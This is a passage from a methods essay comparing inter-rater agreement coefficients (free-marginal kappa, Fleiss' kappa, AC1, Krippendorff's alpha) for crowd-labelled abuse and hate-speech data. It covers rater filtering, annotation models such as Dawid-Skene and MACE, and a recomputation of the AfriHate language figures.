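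| Measure | Variation in true reliability explained | Average error | Average value | Value when answers split 50/50 | Value when answers split 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 69% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ir | 60% | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 31% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
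| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 31% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

True reliability was 0.55 when the right answers were split evenly and 0.56 when they were split 99/1, but the three coefficients that use label shares fell by almost nine tenths. Their estimates of chance agreement were slightly higher in sessions where real chance agreement was lower.

Free-marginal kappa matched average true reliability almost exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out. With two bars it was 0.40 when true reliability was 0.54, and with eight it was 0.64 when true reliability was 0.58. The effect of the category count is clearest in the hardest sessions, where the longest bars differed by one pixel, true reliability was only 0.14, and observed agreement was 0.52. At that agreement, free-marginal kappa is 0.05 with two categories and 0.45 with eight, although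 people were choosing between two bars both times.

### How far the bar experiment applies to abuse

Zhao and colleagues list several limits of their experiment: a visual task, only two raters, at most eight categories, and extra categories that were empty by design. They encourage others to repeat it.

One problem is that the "true" reliability depends on how the experiment defines it, which is also Vach and Gerke's complaint about Gwet. The experiment counts a match as real if one rater knew the answer and the other was lucky. Suppose raters pick the right one of two categories 80% of the time. They agree on the right answer for 64% of items and on the wrong one for 4%, so their true reliability by the experiment's definition is 0.68 − 0.08 = 0.60. For the same raters, Gwet's target is 0.53 and the s² reading of free-marginal kappa gives 0.36. The experiment's value is also observed agreement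 minus a usually small amount, which gives observed agreement an advantage in predicting it.

The other is what happens to the rare category. Suppose the same raters label 1,000 items, only ten of which belong in the rare category. Each rater catches eight of the ten and wrongly adds 198 others. Free-marginal kappa is still 0.36 and the experiment's true reliability is still 0.60, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.02. Zhao and colleagues regard this kind of drop as a bias, because the raters are no worse than before. But 198 of each rater's 206 rare labels are wrong, so someone who needs those labels will find the 0.02 more informative.

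The raters in the experiment also did not know which answer was more common. Zhao and colleagues propose a follow-up study on raters who have expectations about this. People who label abuse have such expectations, since most have read online comments before.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that label shares are a poor guide to how much careful people guess, and that Fleiss' kappa measures their skill poorly when one answer dominates. It is weak evidence for dropping chance correction on crowd platforms, where some workers may not be careful. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating reliability crudely by subtracting about 0.15 from observed agreement. For people who each mark a random 5% of comments, that rule gives a reliability of 0.755.

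The simulation study *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* also supports free-marginal kappa. Prevalence and rater bias affected Maxwell's RE, the two-category version of free-marginal kappa, less than they affected alpha, Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Ir and AC1. This is partly by construction, because RE depends only on observed agreement.

### Zhao, Liu and Deng against Krippendorff

The experiment grew out of an earlier dispute over how to measure agreement. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 measures of agreement, 18 of which correct for chance. They identified 24 assumptions about rater behaviour, illustrated them with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities, and concluded that researchers need a new index. Krippendorff's alpha was one of the main indices they criticised. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) had proposed it as the standard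 for all such work in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.

Krippendorff replied in 2013 that most of the discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". The rejoinder, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, argues that alpha rests on more unrealistic assumptions than any other index, and that Krippendorff could defend it only by redefining reliability.

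In a second round, in the journal *Methodology*, Krippendorff now described reliability as the ability to rely on data for a researcher's intended purpose. Feng and Zhao (2016) replied in *Do Not Force Agreement* that in 2011 he had presented alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. They took reliability to mean whether raters give consistent results.

Much of the dispute comes from this difference in definition. Quarfoot and Levine invented an example in which three teams of three raters each estimate how many years of experience seven pilots have. One team gives 20 ratings of "1" and a single "2". Another team, whose pilots have a wide range of experience, disagrees about all seven. Fleiss' kappa is slightly negative for the first team, the lowest score of the three, and the team that disagrees about every pilot gets the highest. Quarfoot and Levine find this absurd, which it is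 if reliability means consistency.

If reliability means that the ratings distinguish between pilots, the low score is reasonable. The first team rated almost every pilot a beginner, and the one time a rater chose something else, the other two didn't. Their ratings are no evidence that they would recognise an experienced pilot. Krippendorff requires enough variation in the data before judging reliability, and this team's data lack it. Feng and Zhao correctly object that high agreement with low alpha also occurs in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for sufficient variation, so small samples don't explain the whole pattern. But this doesn't settle which of the two questions a researcher should ask.

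In the later bar experiment, which Feng and Zhao both worked on, task difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in AC1's chance term. This goes against their earlier claim that the term rises strongly with difficulty, as it should if it measures guessing. AC1 did well in the experiment largely because its other errors offset one another.

Both definitions are useful for abuse labels. A platform checking whether its moderators handle ordinary traffic the same way needs to measure consistency. A researcher training a classifier to find hate needs labels that separate hateful comments from the rest, and a score that stays high when the labels fail to do so is of little help.

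### How to choose

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, sensibly recommend choosing two or more coefficients whose flaws do the least harm in the given situation. For abuse labels, the choice depends mainly on what the labels are for and how the label shares arose.

In simulations by Zhao and colleagues with two raters, two categories and 2,000 items, the averages of Fleiss', Cohen's and free-marginal kappa, alpha and AC1 were statistically indistinguishable when label shares stayed between 45% and 55%. A researcher can therefore check a pilot batch first and, if its labels are split almost evenly, use any of these coefficients.

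Free-marginal kappa is a good main coefficient when the label shares are uneven because of how the researcher sampled the comments, agreement on every category matters, and every batch under comparison has the same categories. *AfriHate* comes close to meeting these conditions. Its data sets share one set of categories, but for some languages the researchers collected only tweets that already looked abusive, so a ranking of the languages by Fleiss' kappa would partly reflect differences in collection methods. Free-marginal kappa removes the part of this effect that comes from the chance term, but not the part that comes from observed agreement, which also changes if harmless comments are easier to label than abusive ones.

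Free-marginal kappa is a poor main coefficient when the data is meant to find rare abuse, because nearly all of the score then comes from matches on harmless comments. It is also a poor choice for comparing tasks with different numbers of categories, or when the form has a category that nobody used. The 2012 chapter went further and advised against the two-rater version whenever there are three or more categories. That seems too strict for a form with "hateful", "abusive" and "neutral" if raters use all three regularly, but it is good advice for a form with ten kinds of abuse, most of them rarely used.

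| Situation | Main figure | Report next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Label shares nearly even | Any of the coefficients | Observed agreement |
| Uneven shares from sampling, all categories matter, same k throughout | Free-marginal kappa | Fleiss' kappa, label shares, score after shuffling |
| Rare abuse is what matters | Specific agreement on the abuse category | Fleiss' kappa or alpha, number of labels in that category |
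| Tasks with different numbers of categories | Fleiss' kappa or alpha, after merging both tasks into the same yes/no question | Observed agreement on that question |
| A category that nobody used | Fleiss' kappa or alpha | Free-marginal kappa with and without the category |
| Missing labels or an ordered severity scale | Alpha | The distance used, observed agreement |

AC1 did very well in the bar experiment, but the table doesn't list it as a main figure because it gives raters who don't read the items a higher score than any other coefficient does. On abuse data, raters not reading is the failure a researcher most needs to notice. AC1 can still be useful as a second figure, especially for comparing a result with earlier studies that reported it.

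A data set can match two rows at once, typically when hate is rare and sampling is uneven in a three-way task. If anyone will use the hate labels on their own, the row on rare abuse should take priority. Researchers can also report a free-marginal kappa to compare languages.

### Settling the choice in advance

Researchers should choose a coefficient before they see the results, because the order of Fleiss' kappa, free-marginal kappa and AC1 is known beforehand. Anyone who computes all three and reports the highest will always report AC1, whether or not it suits the data. Zhao and colleagues think AC1 is becoming more popular partly because its values are high. They also warn reviewers against demanding alpha merely because it comes out low.

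Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main chance model in advance and reporting observed agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient as a check. The model is best chosen after a pilot batch, which shows roughly how uneven the label shares will be and whether raters use every category. The pilot labels should be left out of the final agreement figure.

For a job with "hateful", "abusive", "neutral" and a "can't tell" button, the plan might read: "Our main figure is specific agreement on 'hateful'. We will also report the share of each label, and Fleiss' kappa and free-marginal kappa over four categories, with 'can't tell' as the fourth." The plan should also give the lowest value the team will accept and what the team will do if agreement falls below it, such as rewriting the instructions and running a new pilot. If 95% of the labels are neutral, a minimum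 of 0.70 is much stricter for Fleiss' kappa than for free-marginal kappa, so the plan has to specify which coefficient the minimum applies to.

If the planned coefficient turns out badly for a reason nobody foresaw, the researcher can add another, as long as the paper still reports the planned result and says that the other was added afterwards. Fleiss' kappa, for example, is undefined when raters call every comment in a language neutral.

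## Handling uneven rater numbers, careless workers and uncertainty

Researchers can choose the coefficient and the number of categories in advance, but crowd labels seldom form a complete table. Some comments have two labels and others five. A few raters may have labelled hundreds of comments, and some may not have read the comments they labelled.

### Comments with different numbers of labels

When comments have different numbers of raters, observed agreement (Po) has more than one reasonable definition. Suppose two raters agree on comment G, and five raters split three to two on comment H. The share of rater pairs that agree is 1/1 on G and 4/10 on H. Averaging over the comments gives (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70. Pooling all the pairs gives 5/11 = 0.45. Krippendorff's alpha weights each comment by its number of labels, which gives (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.4)/7 = 0.57.

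| How to combine comments | Weight of H relative to G | Po for G and H | Free-marginal kappa (yes/no) | Po for Krippendorff's twelve units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over comments | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Weight by number of labels | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Pool all pairs | 10 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.78 |

The last column is closer to ordinary data. Most of Krippendorff's units have three or four labels, so the choice of method matters little there. All three methods estimate the same quantity if the number of labels is unrelated to how hard a comment is to label.

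The number of raters often does depend on a comment's difficulty, though. Suppose a researcher collects three yes/no labels for each of 1,000 comments and buys two more wherever the three raters split. If 200 comments split, Po is 0.87 before the extra labels. With five labels, each of those comments is split four to one or three to two, giving an agreement of 0.6 or 0.4. If half go each way, the average over comments rises to 0.90, while agreement pooled over all rater pairs falls to 0.77. The average has to rise because even a three-to-two split has higher agreement than a two-to-one split, which scores one third. Computing agreement from only the three labels that every comment received avoids this problem, and the extra labels can still help decide the final label.

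Common software, such as the R package irrCAC, averages over comments when computing free-marginal kappa, Fleiss' kappa and AC1 (Gwet, *R/agree.coeff3.raw.r*, 2019). In Python, Perktold's function in statsmodels stops with an error if the rows of the count table have different totals.

That check can easily miss blank labels. If the raw file uses a code such as −1 for a blank, the helper function that builds the count table gives −1 its own column by default. Every row then has the same total and the program runs, but two blanks on one comment count as a match and k is one too high. Some programs instead delete every item with a missing label, as one of the two-rater tests in the R package irr does, according to its CRAN manual. With five raters per comment and one label in ten missing at random, this would discard 41% of the comments.

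It's best to delete comments that only one rater labeled before running irrCAC and to report how many there were. The package leaves them out of Po, but its standard error for free-marginal kappa counts each one as a comment with a value of zero. On Krippendorff's twelve units, one of which has a single label, irrCAC prints a standard error of 0.145, which would be 0.127 without that row. The coefficient is 0.773 either way.

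### A margin of error for the coefficient

Po is an average over comments, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-comment agreements divided by the square root of the number of comments. Free-marginal kappa is Po multiplied by k/(k − 1), minus a constant, so its standard error is the standard error of Po multiplied by k/(k − 1).

With 500 comments, three categories and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the per-comment agreement scores, the standard error of Po is 0.3/√500 = 0.013. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the coefficient's standard error, 0.020, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or ±0.04. A coefficient of 0.67 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.71. Halving the margin takes four times as many comments. Perktold's function doesn't print a standard error, but you can calculate it in a spreadsheet with one agreement score per comment.

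Fleiss' kappa has no such shortcut, because its chance term also varies from sample to sample. Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, works for any coefficient:

1. Draw 500 comments at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each comment keeps all its labels.
2. Compute the coefficient on this new batch.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

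A narrow margin around one coefficient is a poor guide to the precision of another. In the scattered batch of 1,000 comments, free-marginal kappa was 0.94 with a margin of about ±0.02. Specific agreement on "abusive" was 0.23 with a margin of roughly ±0.12, because only 50 comments received any "abusive" vote. A researcher who cares about abuse needs the margin for specific agreement on that label.

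James advises reporting an interval because a p-value shows only whether agreement differs from chance, not how precise the estimate is. In irrCAC's worked output for the twelve units, free-marginal kappa has a p-value of 0.0001 but an interval from 0.45 to 1. For abuse labels the p-value is misleading, because it tests whether the coefficient differs from zero, and raters voting at random can score above 0.9.

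### Few raters, many comments

Resampling over comments shows how much the agreement figure would change with other comments and the same raters. Most researchers also want to know how much it would change with other raters. If one unusually strict person labelled 300 of the 500 comments, most of that person's mismatches have a common cause, but resampling treats them as independent, so the interval is too narrow.

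*Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) measures how much the choice of raters affects AC1, using a study in which nine psychologists each assigned 40 computer-modified images of adolescents to one of five stages of physical development. AC1 was 0.63 with all nine psychologists. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.69 when one was left out, and from 0.59 to 0.72 when two were. The 95% interval was 0.54 to 0.72 when it accounted only for the sampling of images, and 0.48 to 0.78 when it also accounted for the sampling of psychologists. Because the wider interval includes 0.5, the data no longer showed that AC1 was above one half.

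Adding more comments doesn't remove the uncertainty due to raters. In Gwet's simulations with five raters, raters accounted for 24% of the variance of AC1 with 20 items and 33% with 50, because adding items reduces only the variance due to items. Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok job had 1,200 comments with several labels but only six raters, so an interval based on comments alone would be far too narrow.

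Gwet's formula needs every rater to label every item, which rarely happens on a crowd platform. Leaving out one rater at a time works even when labels are incomplete. With R raters, this gives R coefficients, and the standard error is the square root of (R − 1)/R times the sum of their squared distances from their mean. For the nine psychologists the result is 0.073, a somewhat more conservative estimate than the 0.055 from Gwet's formula for the rater part. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for raters and comments. Removing a rater leaves some comments with fewer labels than others, so the calculation should average over comments.

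The rater part is usually small if hundreds of people each labelled a handful of comments, but it is large if a few people supplied most of the labels. The share of labels from the five busiest raters is a quick check.

### Test questions and the removal of raters

Crowd researchers usually remove some raters before they compute agreement. One method is to mix in test comments whose label is beyond dispute and drop anyone who gets too many wrong. Another is to drop the raters who most often disagree with everyone else. Both can raise measured agreement, but they remove different people.

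Suppose careful raters call 10% of comments abusive and agree with each other on 90%. In the table, a fifth of the raters are careless, and either toss a coin for every comment or always click "not abusive". The last two columns show how often each kind of rater agrees with the others, which is the measure a disagreement filter uses.

| Pool | Po | Free-marginal kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Match rate, careful raters | Match rate, careless raters |
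|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.90 | – |
| A fifth toss a coin | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A fifth always click "not abusive" | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A filter based on disagreement with other raters easily finds those who answer at random. But it ranks raters who always click "not abusive" above careful raters, so it would remove the careful raters first. Removing the constant clickers by some other means would improve the labels and raise Fleiss' kappa, but it would slightly lower free-marginal kappa.

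Real careless raters seem to be more like the constant clickers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked at 22 data sets and found only two that still contained labels from people the original researchers had identified as spammers. In DICES-350, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the other, a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 were spammers. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, but those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time.

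Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three methods and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The methods were:

- average Cohen's kappa with the other raters;
- CrowdTruth, a set of scores that rewards agreement but makes allowance for ambiguous items;
- MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true label and what habit they fall back on otherwise.

On DICES-350, Cohen's kappa and MACE classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best at 2% to 4%. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Removing more raters generally reduced the variety of answers and moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of labels alone.

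These are only two data sets, and the spammer labels rest on the original teams' judgement, so some may be wrong. Tests with simulated spammers support the same conclusion. All three methods caught people who answered at random, but only MACE caught people who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES-350. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the high agreement that a constant answer gets. That explanation fits raw agreement better than Cohen's kappa, which is zero between a constant rater and anyone who varies. The constant raters may have been missed because kappa is undefined between two of them, but any filter that rewards agreement with other raters can still miss people who always give the most common answer.

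A filter that drops the raters who agree least with the others is most likely to make mistakes by removing people who sincerely hold a minority view. Suppose a fifth of raters find 30% of all comments abusive, the other raters find those same comments harmless, and everyone agrees on the rest. On average, raters in the minority match the other raters on 76% of comments, and raters in the majority match them on 94%. Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth removes the whole minority and raises observed agreement (Po) from 0.90 to 1.00, even though no rater was careless.

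A filter that removes raters for disagreeing with the others can raise the agreement coefficient even if those raters were careful, so the rise is not evidence that the filter worked. For example, leaving out one of Gwet's nine psychologists raised AC1 from 0.63 to 0.69, and there is no sign that this person was careless.

Test questions avoid the circularity if their answers are beyond dispute. A set of borderline jokes would only test whether raters share the researcher's opinion. The set needs both plainly abusive and harmless comments, or people who always click "not abusive" will pass. Time spent per comment is a useful second signal, which Fleisig and colleagues also recommend. The test questions should stay out of the agreement figure because they are easier than the rest. A paper should report the rule for removing raters, the number removed, and the coefficient before and after removal.

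### Estimating each rater's errors

Instead of deciding whom to remove, a researcher can estimate how far to trust each person. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers. Their model gives every rater a table of probabilities: how often this person says "hateful" when the comment is hateful, how often "abusive" when it is hateful, and so on. The method alternates between two estimates:

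1. Guess each comment's true category from the votes, as probabilities.
2. Treating those guesses as true, estimate each rater's table and the share of comments in each category.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each comment, now giving more weight to raters whose tables show few errors.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose 10% of comments are abusive. One rater catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments. Two others catch only 10% and wrongly flag 1%. If the first rater flags a comment and the other two don't, the majority label is "not abusive". Under the model, the probability that a comment is abusive and gets these three votes is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073, and the probability that it is harmless and gets them is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.018. The comment therefore has about an 80% chance of being abusive. The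 two "not abusive" votes have little effect because these raters would probably have voted that way even if the comment were abusive.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied a model of this type to crowd labels for word meanings and compared it with the usual checks on trained raters. They argue that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good data set. Raters who often disagree can still yield good combined labels, and raters who agree can make the same mistake. The model also estimates how certain each label is, which a single coefficient can't do. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

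Free-marginal kappa assumes that guessers choose every category equally often, whereas MACE estimates each rater's guessing habit from the data. This means MACE can detect a rater who always picks the same category. But in the crowd worker survey, the same answer was the most common one for most questions, and MACE classed simulated spammers who always chose that answer as competent.

These models need a lot of data from each rater. With three categories, the Dawid–Skene table has six free numbers per rater. Someone who labels 300 tweets from a random sample in which 0.3% are hateful will see about one hateful tweet, far too few to estimate how often they catch hate. The models suit jobs in which each rater labels many comments and the researcher has deliberately sampled more abusive ones. The free Python library Crowd-Kit fits the Dawid–Skene model, and its help page, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid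 skene.DawidSkene*, describes the two estimation steps.

They also assume that each comment has one true label, so they treat a sincere minority as bad raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, four fifths in a majority group and the rest in a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the share of items on which the groups truly differed rose, Dawid–Skene, MACE and three other methods stayed accurate for the majority but became less and less accurate for the minority. This was unavoidable, because a single label can't be right for both groups where they differ.

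NUTMEG estimates both a separate label for each group of raters and each rater's carelessness. In simulations, its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, with one right answer per group, so real data will be harder. The researcher also has to know which group each rater belongs to.

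### How reliable the majority label is

Every coefficient so far measures agreement between single raters, but people who use a data set mostly see one combined label per comment. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, therefore argue that researchers should also report how well the combined labels would agree with those from another panel of the same size. Their k is the number of raters, which is written m here because k already stands for categories.

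Wong and Paritosh tested this on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity in meaning. They had crowd workers repeat the ratings twice, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts this gain from the reliability r of a single rater:

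reliability of the mean of m raters = m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

The Spearman-Brown formula, mr/(1 + (m − 1)r), gives the reliability of the mean of m ratings. It follows from splitting the variance in ratings into a share r from real differences between items and a share 1 − r from noise. Averaging m independent ratings keeps the first share and divides the noise by m. A single-rater reliability of 0.4 becomes 5 × 0.4/(1 + 4 × 0.4) = 0.77 for the mean of five raters. For the 13 WordSim ratings, the formula gives 0.95, close to the 0.94 found in the repetition.

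The formula applies to averages, which for a yes/no question means the share of raters who said "abusive", with Fleiss' kappa or alpha used as r. Free-marginal kappa doesn't work as r because it isn't a share of variation. If random votes had a free-marginal kappa of 0.92, the formula would give 0.98 for five raters, even though a second panel's votes would be unrelated to the first's.

Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for majority votes. Two invented batches show why one can't be derived from the single-rater figure alone. In both, half the labels are "abusive" and five raters decide each comment by majority vote.

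| Batch | Single raters (Fleiss' kappa) | Share of five votes (Spearman–Brown) | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment has a right answer, which each rater finds 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The share of people who would call a comment abusive is spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Single raters agree about equally well in the two batches, but the majority label is much less reproducible in the second. Many comments in that batch split raters almost evenly, so the outcome depends on who was on the panel. Abuse labels probably lie somewhere between the two batches.

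The safest way to find the reliability of a majority label is to measure the agreement between the majority labels of two separate panels, for example by having two panels of five label the same 200 comments. If the comments already have ten labels each, a researcher can split each comment's labels at random into two groups of five and compare their majorities at no extra cost.

Wong and Paritosh also resampled the ratings within each item, which gave 0.943 on one of their repetitions. This method needs many ratings per item. If a comment has only three labels, all "not abusive", every resample is also "not abusive", so the method overstates how stable the label is.

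They recommend reporting the single-rater and combined figures together, because adding raters can raise the combined figure even if the instructions stay vague. They leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to the combined figure. A high combined figure also doesn't mean that people agree. If 60% of a pool would call a comment hateful, the majority vote of 101 raters from that pool would be "hateful" about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the pool disagrees.

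## Checking and comparing published figures for abuse labels

Most papers on abuse data print one agreement coefficient and leave out the count table behind it. A reader can still often estimate what the other coefficients would have been, closely enough to tell whether two data sets differ or whether their researchers only used different formulas. Besides the coefficient, this takes four facts:

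- the number of categories, k, including any "unsure" option;
- the number of raters per item;
- the label shares;
- how the researchers selected the items.

The number of raters matters most when a paper gives agreement as a percentage. Some researchers mean the share of matching pairs of ratings, which is the observed agreement (Po), and others mean the share of items on which all raters agreed. If three raters answer a yes/no question and all agree on a share U of the items, then Po = U + (1 − U)/3. Full agreement on 70% of the items therefore gives a Po of 0.80.

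### From one coefficient to another

The usual formula, (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), also runs backwards:

Po = coefficient × (1 − Pe) + Pe

To convert a published free-marginal kappa to Fleiss' kappa, first recover the observed agreement, Po. Chance agreement, Pe, is 1/k for k labels, so Po = κ(1 − 1/k) + 1/k. Fleiss' kappa is then (Po − S)/(1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared label shares. To convert Fleiss' kappa to free-marginal kappa, use S as the chance term in the first step and 1/k in the second.

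S is the weak point because papers rarely publish each category's share of all the votes. They publish its share of the final labels instead, usually after a majority vote, which discards the outvoted raters' votes. Most of the discarded votes were for less common categories, because most items belong to the most common one. The final labels therefore tend to be more lopsided than the votes, and a Fleiss' kappa estimated from them tends to be too low.

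A rough correction is possible. Suppose that no item has more than one outvoted rater, that such items are equally common in every category, and that the outvoted rater was equally likely to have chosen any of the other categories. Each label share then lies closer to 1/k among the votes than among the final labels, by a factor of (1 + κ)/2, where κ is free-marginal kappa. The corrected sum of squares is

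S′ = 1/k + [(1 + κ)/2]² × (S − 1/k)

Real outvoted raters won't behave this neatly. The two estimates, with and without the correction, are best read as a plausible range.

### Fifteen languages in AfriHate

*AfriHate* reports a free-marginal kappa for each language, along with the number of tweets that native speakers labelled hateful, abusive or neutral. The table estimates Fleiss' kappa for 13 of the 15 languages. It leaves out Algerian and Moroccan Arabic because their label counts look swapped. The counts add up to 4,634 tweets for Algerian and 1,250 for Moroccan, but the training and test sets have those totals the other way round.

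| Language | Commonest final label | Published free-marginal kappa | Po | Fleiss' kappa from final labels | Fleiss' kappa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Neutral, 49% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Zulu | Neutral, 54% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Igbo | Abusive, 70% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Hausa | Neutral, 60% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Twi | Abusive, 84% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
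| Yoruba | Abusive, 54% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Abusive, 49% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Amharic | Hateful, 45% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Oromo | Hateful, 46% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Xhosa | Neutral, 52% | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Swahili | Neutral, 45% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Somali | Neutral, 62% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Tigrinya | Hateful, 58% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

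Most languages rank about the same by estimated Fleiss' kappa as by their published figures, but Twi drops from joint fourth to tenth or eleventh. Its published figure is higher than Amharic's (0.75 against 0.63), but its estimated kappa is lower (0.40 or 0.55 against 0.62). Tigrinya is 0.29 below Twi in the published figures but only 0.03 to 0.13 below it in the estimates.

Amharic tweets fell fairly evenly into three categories, so the raters had to tell all three apart, whereas Twi raters could label nearly every tweet "abusive". Random labels in the corrected Twi proportions would still have given a free-marginal kappa of about 0.45, compared with 0.02 for random labels in the Amharic proportions.

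The reversal in the order of Twi and Amharic is fairly reliable, but the size of the gap between them isn't. Twi tweets had three raters each. If no tweet split three ways, a Po of 0.83 means that a quarter of the tweets had one outvoted rater, whose votes make up a twelfth of the total. Even if all of these votes went against "abusive", Twi's Fleiss' kappa could not exceed 0.58. Rounding in the published figure could move this limit by about 0.01 either way.

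The value of k is uncertain because raters could also mark a tweet "Indeterminate" if it was in the wrong language. The researchers later removed those tweets, but if their software counted "Indeterminate" as a fourth category, every Po would be lower. The estimates from the final labels would then be 0.33 for Twi, 0.57 for Amharic and 0.30 for Tigrinya, which leaves their order unchanged.

A smaller uncertainty affects languages where someone had picked out likely abuse beforehand. The final labels there, and therefore the label shares, include that person's vote, which may be missing from the agreement figure. The researchers released the individual labels, so readers can compute exact values.

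The published figures still correctly rank the languages by how often two raters matched. But Twi's 0.75 does not show that its hateful and neutral labels are trustworthy. The researchers also trained a classifier on each language, and for Twi its F1 score was 91 on abusive tweets and 22 on neutral ones. Unreliable labels may have contributed to the low score, and the small number of neutral Twi tweets, only 180 in total, likely did too. A reader could not have guessed either problem from the 0.75.

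### How the choice of items moves the figure

No formula corrects for item selection, because selection changes both the label shares and how hard the items are, which in turn changes the observed agreement, Po.

Researchers usually search for keywords to find enough abuse to label. These searches favour explicit insults, which raters easily agree on, and miss politely phrased hostility. They also bring in harmless uses of the same words. *AfriHate* gives the example of the Hausa word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For this reason, most keyword-selected tweets in its Hausa pilot were neutral.

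For eight of the languages, the researchers therefore added a pre-annotation step. One set of raters picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a pool, and several raters then labelled the selection. The researchers credit this step for the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu. The results across languages partly fit this explanation, with free-marginal kappa averaging 0.73 in the eight languages with pre-annotation and 0.58 in the seven without.

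But the two groups also differ in who did the labelling. Seven of the eight pre-annotated languages had a team of three people (Igbo had six), while the others had between four and 11. Three people who label everything together in one project may well develop shared habits that a larger, changing group doesn't. The published figures aren't enough to separate this effect from that of pre-annotation. The choice of chance term explains little of the gap between the groups, which is 0.17 for free-marginal kappa and 0.14 for the estimated Fleiss' kappa among the 13 languages in the table.

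Similar collection methods can also produce very different label shares. For both Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected the tweets by hand, using keywords and the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. About half of the Kinyarwanda tweets ended up neutral, compared with 5% of the Twi tweets. As a result, the choice of coefficient hardly changes the agreement figure for Kinyarwanda but changes it a lot for Twi. Readers therefore need the label counts as well as a description of the collection method.

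A second Tigrinya data set makes a useful comparison. Gaim, Song and colleagues labelled 13,717 YouTube comments as abusive or not in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025). To avoid depending on a fixed list of slurs, they started from a few seed words of all kinds, including political and religious terms, and used a language model trained on 4.1 million comments to find words that appear in similar contexts. This gave 8,728 words. They chose 15,000 comments that together covered each word at least twice, and added 5,000 at random.

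Their Cohen's kappa was 0.758, far above *AfriHate*'s 0.46 for the same language. Part of the gap comes from the categories. The YouTube raters made one yes/no decision, while the Twitter raters also had to separate hate from other abuse. If 42.6% of the Twitter raters' disagreement was between those two categories, the share Muhumuza and colleagues found in HateXplain, merging them would raise Po from 0.64 to 0.79 and free-marginal kappa from 0.46 to 0.59. Fleiss' kappa would still be about 0.4, because nearly 80% of the merged labels would be "abusive". The rest of the gap could come from the comments, the instructions or the raters.

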